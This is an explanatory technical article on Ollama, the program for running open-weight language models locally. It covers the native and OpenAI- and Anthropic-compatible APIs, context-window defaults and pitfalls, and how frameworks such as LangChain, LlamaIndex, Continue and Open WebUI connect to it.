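# Ollama's OpenAI-compatible API and the software built on it

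## What is Ollama, and how does a program talk to it?

Ollama is a free, open-source program that downloads large language models and runs them on the user's own computer, under macOS, Windows or Linux. It works with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Examples include Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are not open-weight, so developers who want to use them need a hosted API. An API is the set of requests that one program can send to another and the replies it gets. With a hosted API, a company runs the model on its own servers for paying or registered users.

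On disk, an open-weight model is mostly a large file of numbers. The Gemma 4 model that Ollama uses as the running example in its API specification has about 8 billion parameters and takes up 9.6 gigabytes. Running a model, called inference, means splitting text into tokens, which are word pieces, and repeatedly computing the next token. Separate software has to load the file into memory, put the prompt in the format the model requires, spread the arithmetic over whatever graphics card the machine has, and turn the resulting tokens back into text.

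Jeffrey Morgan and Michael Chiang released the first version of Ollama in July 2023. Their first company, Kitematic, had made it easier to install Docker, a system for running software in isolated containers. Docker bought Kitematic in 2015, and their work there became Docker Desktop, launched in 2016. In *all aboard open models* (Ollama, 2026), a funding announcement from July, the founders recall that powerful open models were free to download but hard to get working, while proprietary ones were conveniently available through an API. They also say Ollama reaches 8.9 million developers, which is the company's own monthly count, according to Dina (2026) in *Ollama raises $65M for its open-model AI platform*.

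Most people first use Ollama at the command line, where typing `ollama run gemma4` opens a chat. A separate server process runs the model in the background. Ollama publishes client libraries, which are ready-made code for building requests and reading replies. According to the documentation for its Go library, the command-line tool itself uses that library to reach the server. Other programs can therefore send the same requests and get the same results, so developers can build software on Ollama.

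Those requests make up the native API, Ollama's own format. Their addresses all start with the base URL, `http://localhost:11434/api`. Here, `localhost` means the computer the program is running on, and 11434 is the port, a number the operating system uses to deliver each request to the right program. An endpoint, such as `/api/chat`, is an address that handles one kind of request. The same server also has endpoints under `/v1`, which form a compatibility layer that accepts requests in other companies' formats, including OpenAI's, and translates them.

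### One request from start to finish

Suppose a program wants a single answer. It sends an HTTP POST, the kind of message a browser sends when someone submits a form, with a few lines of JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields:

```
POST http://localhost:11434/api/generate
{"model": "gemma4", "prompt": "Why is the sky blue?"}
```

If the model is already in memory, the server starts work immediately. If not, it compares the memory the model needs with the free memory on the graphics cards. According to Ollama's FAQ, the server puts the whole model on one card if it fits, because this avoids moving data between cards, and otherwise spreads it over all of them. Part or all of a model can also be loaded into system memory, where it usually runs more slowly. If other models are taking up the space, the request waits in a queue until one becomes idle and the server can unload it. The queue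 holds 512 requests by default, and the server returns an error for any beyond that.

Next, the server fits the prompt into the model's template and passes it to one of Ollama's two inference engines, the code that does the arithmetic. InsiderLLM's *Ollama quietly changed how your Mac runs models* (2026) reports that, as of June, Ollama on Apple computers used llama.cpp, an open-source engine, for models in the GGUF file format, which covers most of what users download, and Apple's MLX framework for models in the safetensors format. Both engines still seem to be in active use, since Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) list updates to each in November. The calling program doesn't need to know which engine is running, since the request has no field for it.

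The engine produces tokens one after another, and the server sends the text on as it appears instead of waiting for the end. This is streaming. The native API streams newline-delimited JSON: every line is a complete JSON object with a small piece of the reply. A sample from Ollama's documentation begins and ends like this, with the model name and timestamps removed:

```
{"response": "That", "done": false}
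{"response": "'", "done": false}
{"response": "s", "done": false}
...
{"response": "!", "done": true, "done_reason": "stop"}
```

The program joins the pieces and stops when `done` is true. To get the reply in one object, it adds `"stream": false` to the request. Streaming is on by default for raw HTTP requests but off by default in Ollama's official Python and JavaScript libraries.

An HTTP reply begins with a status code, and 200 means success. If the model crashes partway through a streamed answer, the server has already sent the 200, so it reports the error in another line of JSON with an `error` field. A program that checks only the status code will treat the partial answer as complete.

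### Reading the timings

The last object of a reply also includes counters, with times in nanoseconds. Ollama's *Usage*, a short page on these fields, gives an example in which the model answers an 11-token prompt with a one-line greeting.

| Stage | Tokens | Time in nanoseconds | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the model | – | 101,397,084 | 58% |
| Processing the prompt | 11 | 13,074,791 | 7% |
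| Generating the reply | 18 | 52,479,709 | 30% |
| Remainder | – | 7,608,750 | 4% |
| Total | – | 174,560,334 | |

Generation speed is the number of output tokens divided by the generation time, multiplied by 10^9 to convert nanoseconds to seconds:

18 / 52,479,709 × 10^9 ≈ 343 tokens per second.

Dividing by the total time instead would give about 103 tokens per second, less than a third of the engine's actual speed. Most of the difference comes from loading the model, which took 101 of the 175 milliseconds. A second request sent right after would skip that step and, other things equal, finish in about 73 milliseconds. The engine processed the prompt faster than it generated the reply, at roughly 841 tokens per second, because it can process prompt tokens together but has to generate reply tokens one at a time.

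The example shows how to do the arithmetic, but its figures are useless as a benchmark. Ollama attributes them to Gemma 3, while the API specification lists the same figures, down to the nanosecond, under Gemma 4. The first request of the day also usually has a longer load time than the example's tenth of a second, because reading several gigabytes from an ordinary drive takes seconds.

### The server keeps no conversation

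Like the request above, a chat request is self-contained. A program that uses `/api/chat` sends a list called `messages`, which Ollama's *Generate a chat message* defines as the chat history. Each message has a role: `system` for standing instructions, `user` for the person, `assistant` for the model's earlier replies, and `tool` for the results of functions. The server generates and returns the next message. To continue the conversation, the program adds that reply and the user's new question to its copy of the list, then sends the entire list again.

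Requests therefore grow as the conversation continues. If each question and its answer together come to 300 tokens, the tenth request carries 2,700 tokens of history before the new question. The server can save time by reusing work from earlier requests, and one of its counters shows how many prompt tokens it read from a cache. The program still has to send the history with each request, because the model can't otherwise use the earlier messages.

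Tool calling relies on the same loop. The program includes in its request a list of functions that the model may use, each with a name, a description and a specification of its arguments. The model's reply may contain a structured request to run one of them, for instance a weather lookup with "Paris" as the location. The calling program, not Ollama, runs the function, adds the result to the message list as a `tool` message, and sends everything back so that the model can finish its answer.

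### The endpoints, by purpose

| Endpoint | What it does | Counterpart in an ordinary hosted chat API |
|---|---|---|
| `/api/generate` | Continues a single prompt | Yes, in older text-completion formats |
| `/api/chat` | Produces the next message of a conversation | Yes |
| `/api/embed` | Turns text into vectors | Yes |
| `/api/tags` | Lists the models on the machine | Yes, as a list of models on offer |
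| `/api/show` | Gives a model's licence, template and settings | In part |
| `/api/ps` | Lists the models now in memory | No |
| `/api/pull`, `/api/push` | Downloads or publishes a model | No |
| `/api/create` | Makes a new model from an existing one or from a file | No |
| `/api/copy` | Stores a model under a second name | No |
| `/api/delete` | Removes a model from the disk | No |

`/api/generate` has some uses that `/api/chat` does not. A program can send the text before a gap and, in the `suffix` field, the text after it, and a model trained to do so fills in the middle. Code editors need this to complete a line in the middle of a file. The `raw` setting switches off the template, for programs that format their own prompts.

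`/api/embed` returns an embedding, a vector of typically 384 to 1,024 numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so a program can search documents by comparing a question's vector with the vectors of their passages. Ollama advises using the same embedding model for the question and the passages, since vectors from different models are not comparable. By default, the endpoint cuts off input that is too long for the model, but setting `truncate` to false makes it return an error instead.

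The bottom half of the table exists because the user of a local model also operates it. A hosted provider decides which models to keep on its machines and when to load them, and gives customers at most some control over versions they have fine-tuned themselves. With Ollama, the user or an application acting for the user makes those decisions. An application can check `/api/tags` for the model it needs, download it through `/api/pull` if it is missing, and draw a progress bar from the byte counts that stream back. `/api/create` can save a system prompt and default settings in a new named model. In the specification's example, `mario` is Gemma 4 plus one sentence of instructions. The endpoint can also quantize a model as it imports it, storing the parameters in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine.

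### Context size and time in memory

Requests to generate text can include an `options` object. Some of its fields are common in hosted APIs, such as `temperature`, which controls how random the output is, and `seed`, which makes the output reproducible. The `num_ctx` field, which is more specific to running a model locally, sets the context window, the number of tokens of prompt and reply that the model can handle at once.

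A hosted provider sets that number and pays for the memory behind it. On a local machine, a longer window takes more of the user's own memory, so Ollama often starts a model with a much smaller window than it can handle. The specification lists a maximum of 131,072 tokens for Gemma 4, but its example of the same model in memory shows a window of 4,096. Ollama's documentation is inconsistent about the default. The FAQ gives 4,096 tokens for everyone, while the page on context length bases it on graphics memory: about 4,000 tokens below 24 GiB, 32,000 from 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. `/api/ps` reports the window actually in use, so checking it is safer than relying on either page.

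The small default matters because the conversation history grows with each exchange. At 300 tokens per exchange, a 4,096-token window fills up during the fourteenth exchange. The Go library has options for handling a full window, one of which shortens the history to fit, so the model answers without part of the conversation. For web search, agents and coding tools, Ollama recommends a window of at least 64,000 tokens, about sixteen times the default on a machine with a modest graphics card.

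`keep_alive` sets how long the model stays in memory after a request. The default is five minutes. A program can send a duration such as `"10m"`, a number of seconds, zero to unload the model immediately, or any negative number to keep it loaded indefinitely. A request with a model name and no prompt only loads the model, so an application can do this slow step while its user is still typing. Hosted chat APIs seldom have such a setting, because the provider manages the memory.

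### No key, and one machine

The local Ollama server does not require an API key, the secret that a program sends with every request to a hosted API to identify the customer. It does not need one because, by default, it listens only on 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself, so other machines cannot connect. Cloud models, which run on Ollama's servers, require an account even when a program calls them through the same local address.

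Any program on the computer can therefore use or delete a model. By default, the server accepts cross-origin browser requests only from local addresses, and the owner has to approve other sites and browser extensions by name. The owner can open the server to other machines by changing one environment variable, `OLLAMA_HOST`. This does not make the server require a key, so an owner who wants one has to put a proxy server in front of Ollama to check it.

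## How does Ollama imitate OpenAI's API, and what is missing?

A program written for OpenAI's hosted models can't send its requests unchanged to Ollama's `/api/chat`, because the two APIs arrange the same information differently. OpenAI's Chat Completions API takes a list of messages at `/v1/chat/completions` and returns the next message. By early 2024 this incompatibility affected a lot of software, including many applications that used OpenAI's format but had no other connection to OpenAI.

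According to the handbook of Modular, a company that makes software for serving models, servers imitate Chat Completions because client libraries and frameworks already support it, and a server that accepts the format works with all of them. The open-source engines vLLM and SGLang accept it too. ellmer, a package for the statistics language R, has one function for connecting to all such servers, and the user supplies the base URL of Ollama, vLLM or a cloud provider. In *Create chat completion*, its reference page for the format, OpenAI now recommends the newer Responses API for new projects. Modular says that support for Responses on other companies' servers still varies.

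### The release of February 2024

Ollama added its compatibility layer on 8 February 2024. A program that uses OpenAI's own Python library reaches a local Llama 2 like this:

```
client = OpenAI(
    base_url='http://localhost:11434/v1',
    api_key='ollama',
)
response = client.chat.completions.create(
    model='llama2',
    messages=[{'role': 'user', 'content': 'Why is the sky blue?'}],
)
```

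Only two values have to change, the base URL and the model name. OpenAI's library also requires an API key, but the server ignores it, so the program can pass any string. The announcement, Ollama's *OpenAI compatibility* (2024), shows the same changes for a sample chat application built with Vercel's AI SDK, which takes two edits to one file, and for AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for applications with several agents.

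Ollama called this "initial experimental support" and listed four features it was considering: embeddings, function (or tool) calling, vision and log probabilities. It has since added the first three. pkg.go.dev's *openai* (2025), the reference for Ollama's translation code, dates the embeddings and tool-calling structures to version 0.2.6, and Ollama now lists image input as supported. It still lists log probabilities, which show how likely each token was according to the model, as unsupported in `/v1`, although it has added them to the native API.

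### How the translation works

Here is one request in OpenAI's format, followed by its native equivalent:

```
POST http://localhost:11434/v1/chat/completions
{"model": "gemma4",
 "messages": [{"role": "user", "content": "Why is the sky blue?"}],
 "max_tokens": 100,
 "stop": "END"}

POST http://localhost:11434/api/chat
{"model": "gemma4",
 "messages": [{"role": "user", "content": "Why is the sky blue?"}],
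 "stream": false,
 "options": {"num_predict": 100, "stop": ["END"]}}
```

The OpenAI-style and native requests contain the same messages. The native request uses a different name for the limit on the reply's length, puts the settings under `options`, and gives the stop text as a list. It also has to turn streaming off, because raw native requests stream by default and OpenAI's don't.

Middleware makes the conversion. This is code that a web server runs around the function that handles a request. A copy of Ollama's source code from 2024 shows the order of events:

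1. The middleware parses the JSON into a structure with one slot for each OpenAI field it knows. If the JSON is malformed or the message list is empty, it returns an error with status 400.
2. It builds a native chat request from that structure, renaming and rearranging fields as above.
3. It replaces the body of the incoming request with the native one and passes it on, so the model runs exactly as it would for a native call.
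4. It intercepts the native reply and repackages it. The text goes into a list called `choices`, which always has one entry, and the token counters become `prompt_tokens` and `completion_tokens`.

For a streamed reply, the middleware repeats the last step for every piece. OpenAI's format uses server-sent events, in which each piece follows the word `data:` and a blank line separates it from the next. With most fields removed, a stream looks like this:

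```
data: {"choices": [{"index": 0, "delta": {"content": "That"}}]}

data: {"choices": [{"index": 0, "delta": {"content": "'s"}}]}

data: [DONE]
```

A `/v1` reply has no fields for loading and generation times, so a program can't use it to calculate the engine's speed, as it can with a native reply.

The translation can also change or drop a request's settings. In the 2024 code, the middleware set the temperature to 1.0 if the request omitted it, which would override a default the user had saved in the model. If the request included a temperature, the middleware doubled it. Because of a misspelling in the same file, the middleware looked for a field called `presence_penalty_penalty` and ignored the real `presence_penalty` setting, which discourages repetition, without reporting an error. The package reference from July 2025 has the correct spelling.

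According to Ollama's commit history, in October 2025 the developers separated the conversion code from the middleware that connects it to the web server. Until March 2026, the middleware labelled all errors as if they had status 500, a general server failure, but it now uses the actual status. That month Ollama also stopped translating `/v1` requests for cloud models. The local server had been converting them to native format and converting the answers back, although the cloud service already accepted OpenAI's format. This double conversion caused errors. The server now forwards such requests almost unchanged, so a local and a cloud model behind the same address can treat the same field differently.

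### What the `/v1` endpoints accept

Ollama's documentation marks each field as supported or not:

| Endpoint | Main fields it accepts | Fields and features it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| `/v1/chat/completions` | `messages`, `tools`, `response_format`, `stream`, `temperature`, `top_p`, `max_tokens`, `stop`, `seed`, `reasoning_effort`, both repetition penalties | `tool_choice`, `n`, `logit_bias`, `user`, log probabilities, image URLs |
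| `/v1/completions` | `prompt` (one string only), `suffix`, most of the same settings | `best_of`, `echo`, `n`, `logit_bias`, `user`, log probabilities |
| `/v1/responses` | `input`, `instructions`, `tools`, `stream`, `temperature`, `top_p`, `max_output_tokens` | `previous_response_id`, `conversation`, `truncation` |
| `/v1/embeddings` | `input` as text or a list of texts, `dimensions`, encoding format | `input` as tokens, `user` |
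| `/v1/images/generations` (experimental) | `prompt`, `size`, `response_format` | `n`, `quality`, `style`, `user` |
| `/v1/models` | Lists models; adding a name gives one model's details | – |

In April 2026 Ollama also added `/v1/audio/transcriptions`, for models that can process sound.

### What the gaps do to a program

The most awkward omission for agents is `tool_choice`. In OpenAI's API, the value `required` forces the model to call at least one function. Dan Holloran, a software developer, points out in *Ollama in Your Dev Loop* (2026) that a local model can still answer in prose, so the program has to handle that case. A program can easily imitate the opposite setting, which forbids tool calls, by leaving the tools out of the request.

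The `n` field sets how many alternative answers to return for one prompt, for instance so that a program can take a majority vote. Ollama returns only one, so a program that needs five has to send five requests with different seeds, and code that reads the second entry of `choices` will fail.

`logit_bias` lets a program raise or lower the chance of particular tokens, such as "yes" and "no" in a classifier. Settings written for an OpenAI model wouldn't carry over to a local model anyway, because they identify tokens by number and each model family numbers its tokens differently. A JSON schema that permits only the two answers has much the same effect.

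Ollama can ignore these three settings without returning an error. The request structure in the July 2025 package reference has no field for any of them, and Go's JSON parser skips unknown fields by default. A developer who tests only whether the request succeeds would not notice. Ollama does reject image URLs, and its error message has been clearer since January 2026. The calling program has to download the image and include it in the request as base64 text, which is about a third larger than the original file.

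Ollama added support for OpenAI's Responses API in version 0.13.3, in December 2025, but it doesn't store conversations. OpenAI can keep a conversation on its servers, so that a program sends only the new input and the identifier of the previous response. With Ollama, the program must resend the history, as it does with `/api/chat`. This partial support still matters to newer software such as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which uses the Responses format by default when it runs on Ollama.

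Sources disagree about whether `/v1` supports JSON schemas, which specify the fields and types that an answer must contain. Ollama's documentation lists `response_format` as supported, and the package reference has included a structure for schemas since version 0.5.0. UCSF's *Using Ollama through the OpenAI API in R*, a university tutorial, sends Qwen3 8B a schema with three required text fields through `/v1/chat/completions`. The prompt asks only for the model's name and maker, but the reply also includes the third field, a knowledge cutoff date, and passes a validator. Heiervang Technologies' *Ollama*, a compatibility guide, lists schemas as ignored, but it is out of date on other points, since it also lists image and audio endpoints as absent.

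However, the date comes back partly in Chinese, which is valid because the schema requires only text. A schema controls the format of an answer but doesn't ensure its accuracy, so Holloran advises checking every reply. He also warns that Ollama's cloud models do not support schemas. A program that switches from a local model to a cloud model can therefore lose this feature without any change to its code.

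### The missing context setting

OpenAI's format has no field for the size of the context window, so a program that uses `/v1` gets Ollama's default. Ollama's *Context length* lists defaults from about 4,000 tokens up to 256,000 on machines with at least 48 GiB of graphics memory. Most laptops get the 4,000-token default, according to Holloran.

The default depends on memory because the engine's KV cache stores intermediate results for every token in the window. Hardware Corner's *What Is Context Length in LLMs and How It Impacts Your VRAM* reports that a compressed version of Qwen3 30B and its cache took up 20 GB with a 16,000-token window and 58 GB with a 256,000-token window. Flash Attention, which does the same arithmetic but uses less memory, reduced the 58 GB to 42 GB. Almost all of the increase comes from the larger window, since the model stays the same size.

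Consider a company's support assistant that runs on a laptop with a 4,096-token window. One request might contain:

| Part of the request | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 900 |
| Definitions of six tools | 1,100 |
| Passages from the company's handbook | 3,500 |
| The customer's question | 150 |
| Total | 5,650 |

The request exceeds the window by 1,554 tokens, more than a quarter of the request's length, and the reply needs room as well. The server usually drops the excess and returns a normal answer with a normal status code, though a program might expect an error. If the missing part held the refund policy, the model will answer without it, and the developer may conclude that the model is bad at reading. The same request would fit more than forty times over on a workstation with 48 GiB, so the fault can appear on one developer's machine but not another's.

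This happened in a test for Brethof AI's October 2026 *Ollama CLI review*, which covers version 0.40.8. Using a graphics card with less than 24 GB of memory, the reviewers gave Qwen3.5 9B the text of a handbook. Ollama cut the text and recorded this only in its log, and the model could not give the answer until the reviewers raised the context limit. The Autodidacts' blog post *How to increase Ollama context length* describes another symptom, in which a model for reading text in images returned nothing when the limit was 4,096 tokens.

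One remedy is to set a larger window for the whole server when it starts:

```
OLLAMA_CONTEXT_LENGTH=64000 ollama serve
```

This needs no change to the application, but the larger default applies to every model the server loads, including those used for short tasks. Hardware Corner measured Qwen3 30B using 24 GB of memory with a context window of about 65,000 tokens, even with Flash Attention, so Ollama's recommended minimum for agents would just about fill a 24 GB card.

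The other remedy makes use of a field that OpenAI's format does have, the model name. The user writes a short file, called a Modelfile, that names an existing model and a window size. Holloran's example is:

```
FROM qwen3:8b
PARAMETER num_ctx 32768
```

The command `ollama create qwen3-32k -f Modelfile` then saves this combination as a new model. Programs that request `qwen3-32k` get the larger window, and other models keep their own settings. Programs that can use the native API can more simply send `num_ctx` with each request.

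The server-wide variable had no effect for the Autodidacts blogger, who had to find another way, so the change is worth checking. After a request, `ollama ps` shows the window in use and how the model is divided between the graphics card and the processor. If part of the model has moved to the processor, the larger window didn't fit in graphics memory, and replies will be slower.

### Giving a local model a familiar name

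Some applications let the user change the base URL but have a fixed model name, such as `gpt-3.5-turbo`. Ollama suggests copying a local model to that name:

```
ollama cp llama3.2 gpt-3.5-turbo
```

The command changes only the label, so Llama 3.2 then answers requests for `gpt-3.5-turbo`. The reply includes the model name the program asked for, so anyone who later reads the application's logs could mistake a small local model's output for OpenAI's. It is best to use a copied name only on a private machine, or at least to record it somewhere.

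### The layer for Anthropic's format

Some software accepts only Anthropic's own format, the Messages API. Ollama added a compatibility layer for it at `/v1/messages` in version 0.14.0, announced on 16 January 2026 in *Claude Code with Anthropic API compatibility*. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, set one environment variable to a dummy key and another to the local server's address, `http://localhost:11434`, without the `/v1` that OpenAI's library needs. Copying a model under a new name also works for software that requires a fixed Claude model name.

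The layer handles text, base64 images, tool calls, streaming and the separate reasoning that some models produce before an answer. As of May 2026, the unsupported features included `tool_choice`, PDF files, citations, batches of requests and the endpoint for counting tokens in advance. Other features work only partly. Ollama accepts `budget_tokens`, which is meant to limit how long a model reasons, but doesn't enforce it. Token counts in replies are approximate. A program that relies on either figure to control length or cost will get misleading results.

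According to Ollama's November 2026 documentation, a program that connects directly to Ollama's cloud, instead of through the local server, needs a valid key and must send an API version of 2023-06-01 or later.

A bug in this layer could slow Ollama down. Ollama can reuse its earlier work on a conversation only up to the point where the new request differs from the old one. When the layer translated past tool calls, it did not preserve the order of their arguments, so the same call could reach the model as "city, date" in one request and "date, city" in the next. The server then had to process the conversation again from that point, even though the meaning was unchanged. Ollama fixed this in March 2026 by keeping the arguments in their original order.

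## How did LangChain, LlamaIndex, Continue, Open WebUI and coding agents build on it?

Developers can connect their software to Ollama by writing an adapter between their project's general model interface and Ollama's native API, or by changing the base URL of an existing OpenAI client. Spring AI, a framework for adding language models to Java applications, supports both.

Spring's native adapter gives developers most of the controls for running a model locally. According to Spring's *Ollama Chat*, a configuration file can set the context window, how long the model stays in memory, whether a reasoning model thinks before answering, and a JSON schema for the answer. The adapter can also download a missing model when the application starts. Spring leaves this off by default and advises against it in production, because the application can't finish starting until the download ends. The download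 has a default time limit of five minutes, so a 9.6-gigabyte model such as Gemma 4 would need a steady 256 megabits per second.

The OpenAI client needs only two lines of configuration:

```
spring.ai.openai.chat.base-url=http://localhost:11434/v1
spring.ai.openai.chat.model=mistral
```

Spring suggests sending Ollama's own settings, such as `top_k` and `repeat_penalty`, through the `extraBody` option, which adds them to the request. This may have no effect, since Ollama doesn't list either setting among its supported `/v1` fields. A quick test is to set `top_k` to 1, which restricts the model to its most likely token at every step, and see whether repeated answers become identical.

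| | Native adapter | OpenAI client |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Set in the application | Set on the server or in a saved model |
| Time in memory | Set in the application | No field in OpenAI's format |
| Missing model | The adapter can download it | The user downloads it beforehand |
| Reasoning text | Under `thinking` | Under `reasoningContent` |
| Moving to another server | Needs a different adapter | Needs a new base URL, key and model name |

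A native adapter also needs more upkeep. Ollama introduced tool calling in July 2024, and *Spring AI with Ollama Tool Support* (Tzolov, 2024) announced matching support the same week. The documentation is harder to keep current. Spring's still lists the default context window as 2,048 tokens, although Ollama's now gives defaults starting at about 4,000.

Many smaller projects reuse the OpenAI client. Pydantic built the Ollama class in its Python agent framework around its existing OpenAI class, with the local `/v1` address as the default. The drawback, according to the Tidyverse documentation for the R package ellmer, is that users can enlarge the context window only by creating a custom model. Posit's *ChatOllama*, part of a Python package, requires OpenAI's library, while LangChain's class of the same name uses the native API, so a class's name doesn't always indicate which option its developers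 chose.

### LangChain

LangChain is a framework for chaining language-model tasks, such as searching documents and then writing an answer from them. It added support for Ollama in August 2023, a month after Ollama's first release and six months before the compatibility layer, so it had to use the native API. Martin and Lee's *Adds Ollama as an LLM* added a class that sent prompts to the server at `localhost:11434`, along with Ollama's own settings, including `num_ctx`. Later that year, the blog post *Using Ollama with LangChainGo* described LangChain and related tools as seemingly the most common way to reach Ollama from a program.

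The chat version, ChatOllama, followed on 23 August. The code in Sarsen, Kim and colleagues (2023), *Adds ChatOllama*, joined the messages into a single text, using the markers that Llama 2 expects around each turn, and sent it to the native endpoint for single prompts. This tied the class to one family of models and duplicated work that Ollama's template already did. In the commit's sample run, the model answered sensibly even though the marker that opens a user's turn appears three times in a row among the prompt's tokens, apparently because the example prompt, the adapter and the template each added one.

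LangChain later moved the adapter into a separate package, `langchain-ollama`, which its developers can update without releasing the whole framework. The release history from LangChain (2025) dates version 0.1.0 to 22 July 2024 and version 1.0.0 to 17 October 2025. Today a user installs the package, downloads a model through Ollama and writes:

```
from langchain_ollama import ChatOllama
model = ChatOllama(model="gpt-oss:20b",
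                   validate_model_on_init=True)
```

The second setting, which LangChain added in version 0.3.4, immediately stops the program with an error if the model is not on the machine. The package has a similar class for embeddings, and LangChain's *Ollama integrations* covers both local and cloud models.

LangChain uses Ollama's native API, which has let it adopt Ollama's features directly. Version 0.3.0 of the adapter, released in March 2025, made Ollama's own JSON schema feature the default way to get structured answers. Earlier versions defaulted to asking the model to call a made-up function whose arguments were the desired fields. If a model reasons by default and the developer hasn't set `reasoning`, LangChain leaves the reasoning between tags in the main answer, so a program that displays or searches the answer will pick up the reasoning too. Setting `reasoning` to true puts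 it in a separate field.

### LlamaIndex and private documents

LlamaIndex is a framework for answering questions from a user's own documents, usually through a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *LlamaIndex in Python*, by Pozo Ramos, explains that a program loads the documents, builds a searchable index and queries a model with the relevant material as context. To find that material, LlamaIndex splits the documents into passages and uses embeddings to pick the ones closest to the question. It then sends them with the question to a chat model running in Ollama, which writes the answer.

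The framework's Ollama adapter uses the native API. It has been a separate package since 3 February 2024, five days before Ollama released its compatibility layer, and LlamaIndex's *llama-index llms ollama integration* lists version 0.10.1 from March 2026. A short program for a folder called `data` looks like this, with the import lines left out:

```
Settings.embed_model = resolve_embed_model("local:BAAI/bge-small-en-v1.5")
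Settings.llm = Ollama(model="llama3.1:latest", request_timeout=120.0)

documents = SimpleDirectoryReader("data").load_data()
index = VectorStoreIndex.from_documents(documents)
print(index.as_query_engine().query("What is our refund policy?"))
```

The adapter times out after 30 seconds by default. A local server may spend much of that time loading the model and then processing several long passages, so LlamaIndex's examples set the timeout to 120 seconds, with 300 given as an option.

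LlamaIndex's *Starter Tutorial (Using Local LLMs)* uses Llama 3.1 8B with a small embedding model and puts the memory requirement at about 32 GB. The older *Starter Tutorial (Local Models)* gave the same figure for Mistral 7B, so 32 GB is probably a generous rule of thumb. The University of Delaware's *RAG Demo* has the same structure, with one script that builds the index from a folder of text files and another that answers questions through Ollama.

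The `embed_model` line is easy to overlook, and leaving it out can send private documents to another company. In the TypeScript version of the framework, if a developer changes only the chat model to Ollama, the program still calls OpenAI to embed and index the data, according to LlamaIndex's *Local LLMs*. The user's own computer generates the answers, but OpenAI has already received the text of the documents. Developers can catch this by running the program with the network disconnected.

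### Continue

Continue is an open-source coding assistant for the editors VS Code and JetBrains. It can discuss code in a chat panel, rewrite a selected passage, and suggest the next few words or lines as the programmer types. Users configure it in a file called `config.yaml`. For Ollama, the shortest useful entry in Continue's *Ollama guide* tells the extension to list whatever models are installed:

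```
models:
  - name: Autodetect
    provider: ollama
    model: AUTODETECT
```

The user can add roles to each entry, such as `chat`, `edit` and `autocomplete`. An entry needs no address unless Ollama runs on another machine. In that case, the user adds an `apiBase`, according to the Continue documentation.

Using separate models for chat and completion makes sense because people will wait a few seconds for a chat answer, but a completion is useless once they have typed the line themselves. An older page of Continue's documentation therefore recommended Llama 3.1 8B for chat and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B for completion, with Nomic Embed Text for searching the code. On a machine that can't hold all three in memory, Ollama has to unload one model to make room for another, and the programmer waits each time. Using one small model for everything may then be more comfortable.

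Continue usually detects whether an Ollama model can call tools or read images, but detection can fail for models with custom names. The user then has to list the model's capabilities in the configuration file. This can affect users who save a model under a new name to give it a larger context window.

Continue can also use its OpenAI client. UCSB's *Continue VSCode* has students and staff enter `provider: openai` and the address of the university's server, which runs Gemma 4 31B and other models. The same entry with `http://localhost:11434/v1` would reach Ollama, but it wouldn't automatically list the installed models, so there is little reason to prefer it.

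### Open WebUI

Open WebUI is a web application with a ChatGPT-like interface for local models. Timothy Jaeryang Baek created it as Ollama WebUI. The earliest commits listed in a copy of its repository, *(Reskinned) User-friendly WebUI for LLMs (Formerly Ollama WebUI)* (2024), added the chat feature on 8 October 2023. The same copy dates the name change to 16 and 17 February 2024.

By then the old name no longer described the program well. The Open WebUI project page from 2024 lists connections through OpenAI's format to LM Studio, another program for running local models, and to the hosted services Mistral and OpenRouter. The application also uses Ollama's native API, which lets an administrator download, delete and create Ollama models from the browser. Renaming the project to open-webui also changed the name of the Docker volume, the storage area that holds the user database and chats.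 Anyone who only ran the new installation command would have started with an empty volume, and the project published a migration guide.

Open WebUI often connects to Ollama without any setup. Willison (2024) reports in *Open WebUI* that he could chat with Llama 3.2 the first time he started the program, because it had found the Ollama server already running on his laptop. If Ollama runs elsewhere, the user sets `OLLAMA_BASE_URL`. The most common difficulty comes from Docker. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 means the container itself, so Open WebUI can't use that address to reach Ollama on the host computer. The project's fix is the option `--network=host`, which makes the container share the computer's network.

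#### How the relay protects Ollama

Suppose an office wants twenty people to use one machine with a good graphics card. If each person's browser contacted Ollama directly, the owner would have to open the Ollama server, which checks no key, to the whole network. Open WebUI avoids this by relaying the requests:

1. The user logs in, and the browser sends the chat request to Open WebUI's server, at an address that begins with `/ollama/api`.
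2. The server checks what that user may do. Only administrators can download or create models, and they can restrict which models other people see.
3. The server forwards the request to Ollama, which can keep listening only on its own machine.
4. Ollama's answer returns by the same path.

Users can bypass Open WebUI's login if the owner has also opened Ollama's port, 11434, to the office network. Open WebUI can also share requests among several Ollama machines. It can issue per-user API keys, which Ollama lacks, to programs that use OpenAI's libraries.

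Open WebUI's latest version at the end of November 2026 was 0.13.5. Its developers now describe it as a home for local models through Ollama, models behind OpenAI-compatible APIs, and agents that connect through the Agent Client Protocol. One of its Docker images still includes Ollama.

#### The branding licence

Open WebUI has changed its licence several times. The website Is it really FOSS?, which examines claims to be free and open-source software, lists Apache 2.0, MIT, a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, MIT again and BSD 3-Clause before the current one. Most of these let anyone change the program and redistribute it under another name. Version 0.6.6, on 19 April 2025, ended that. Whoever runs or distributes the program must now keep the Open WebUI name and logo visible, with three exceptions:

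- installations with at most 50 users in any 30-day period;
- contributors of substantial code who have written permission;
- customers with an enterprise licence that allows the change.

A firm with 40 users can therefore put its own logo on the program. A university with 4,000 users can't do that or add its logo beside the original, but it may include a small notice that it manages the service. Neither has to pay if it keeps the original branding.

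The Open WebUI team explains that some companies had removed the branding, sold the program as their own work, hidden from customers that it was free, and then asked the original developers for support. The team says the new licence does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. The project had already begun to protect its name. UK IPO's *Trade Mark Journal No.2025/024* (2025) records a US trademark claim by Open WebUI, Inc. from 4 February 2025, ten weeks before the clause took effect.

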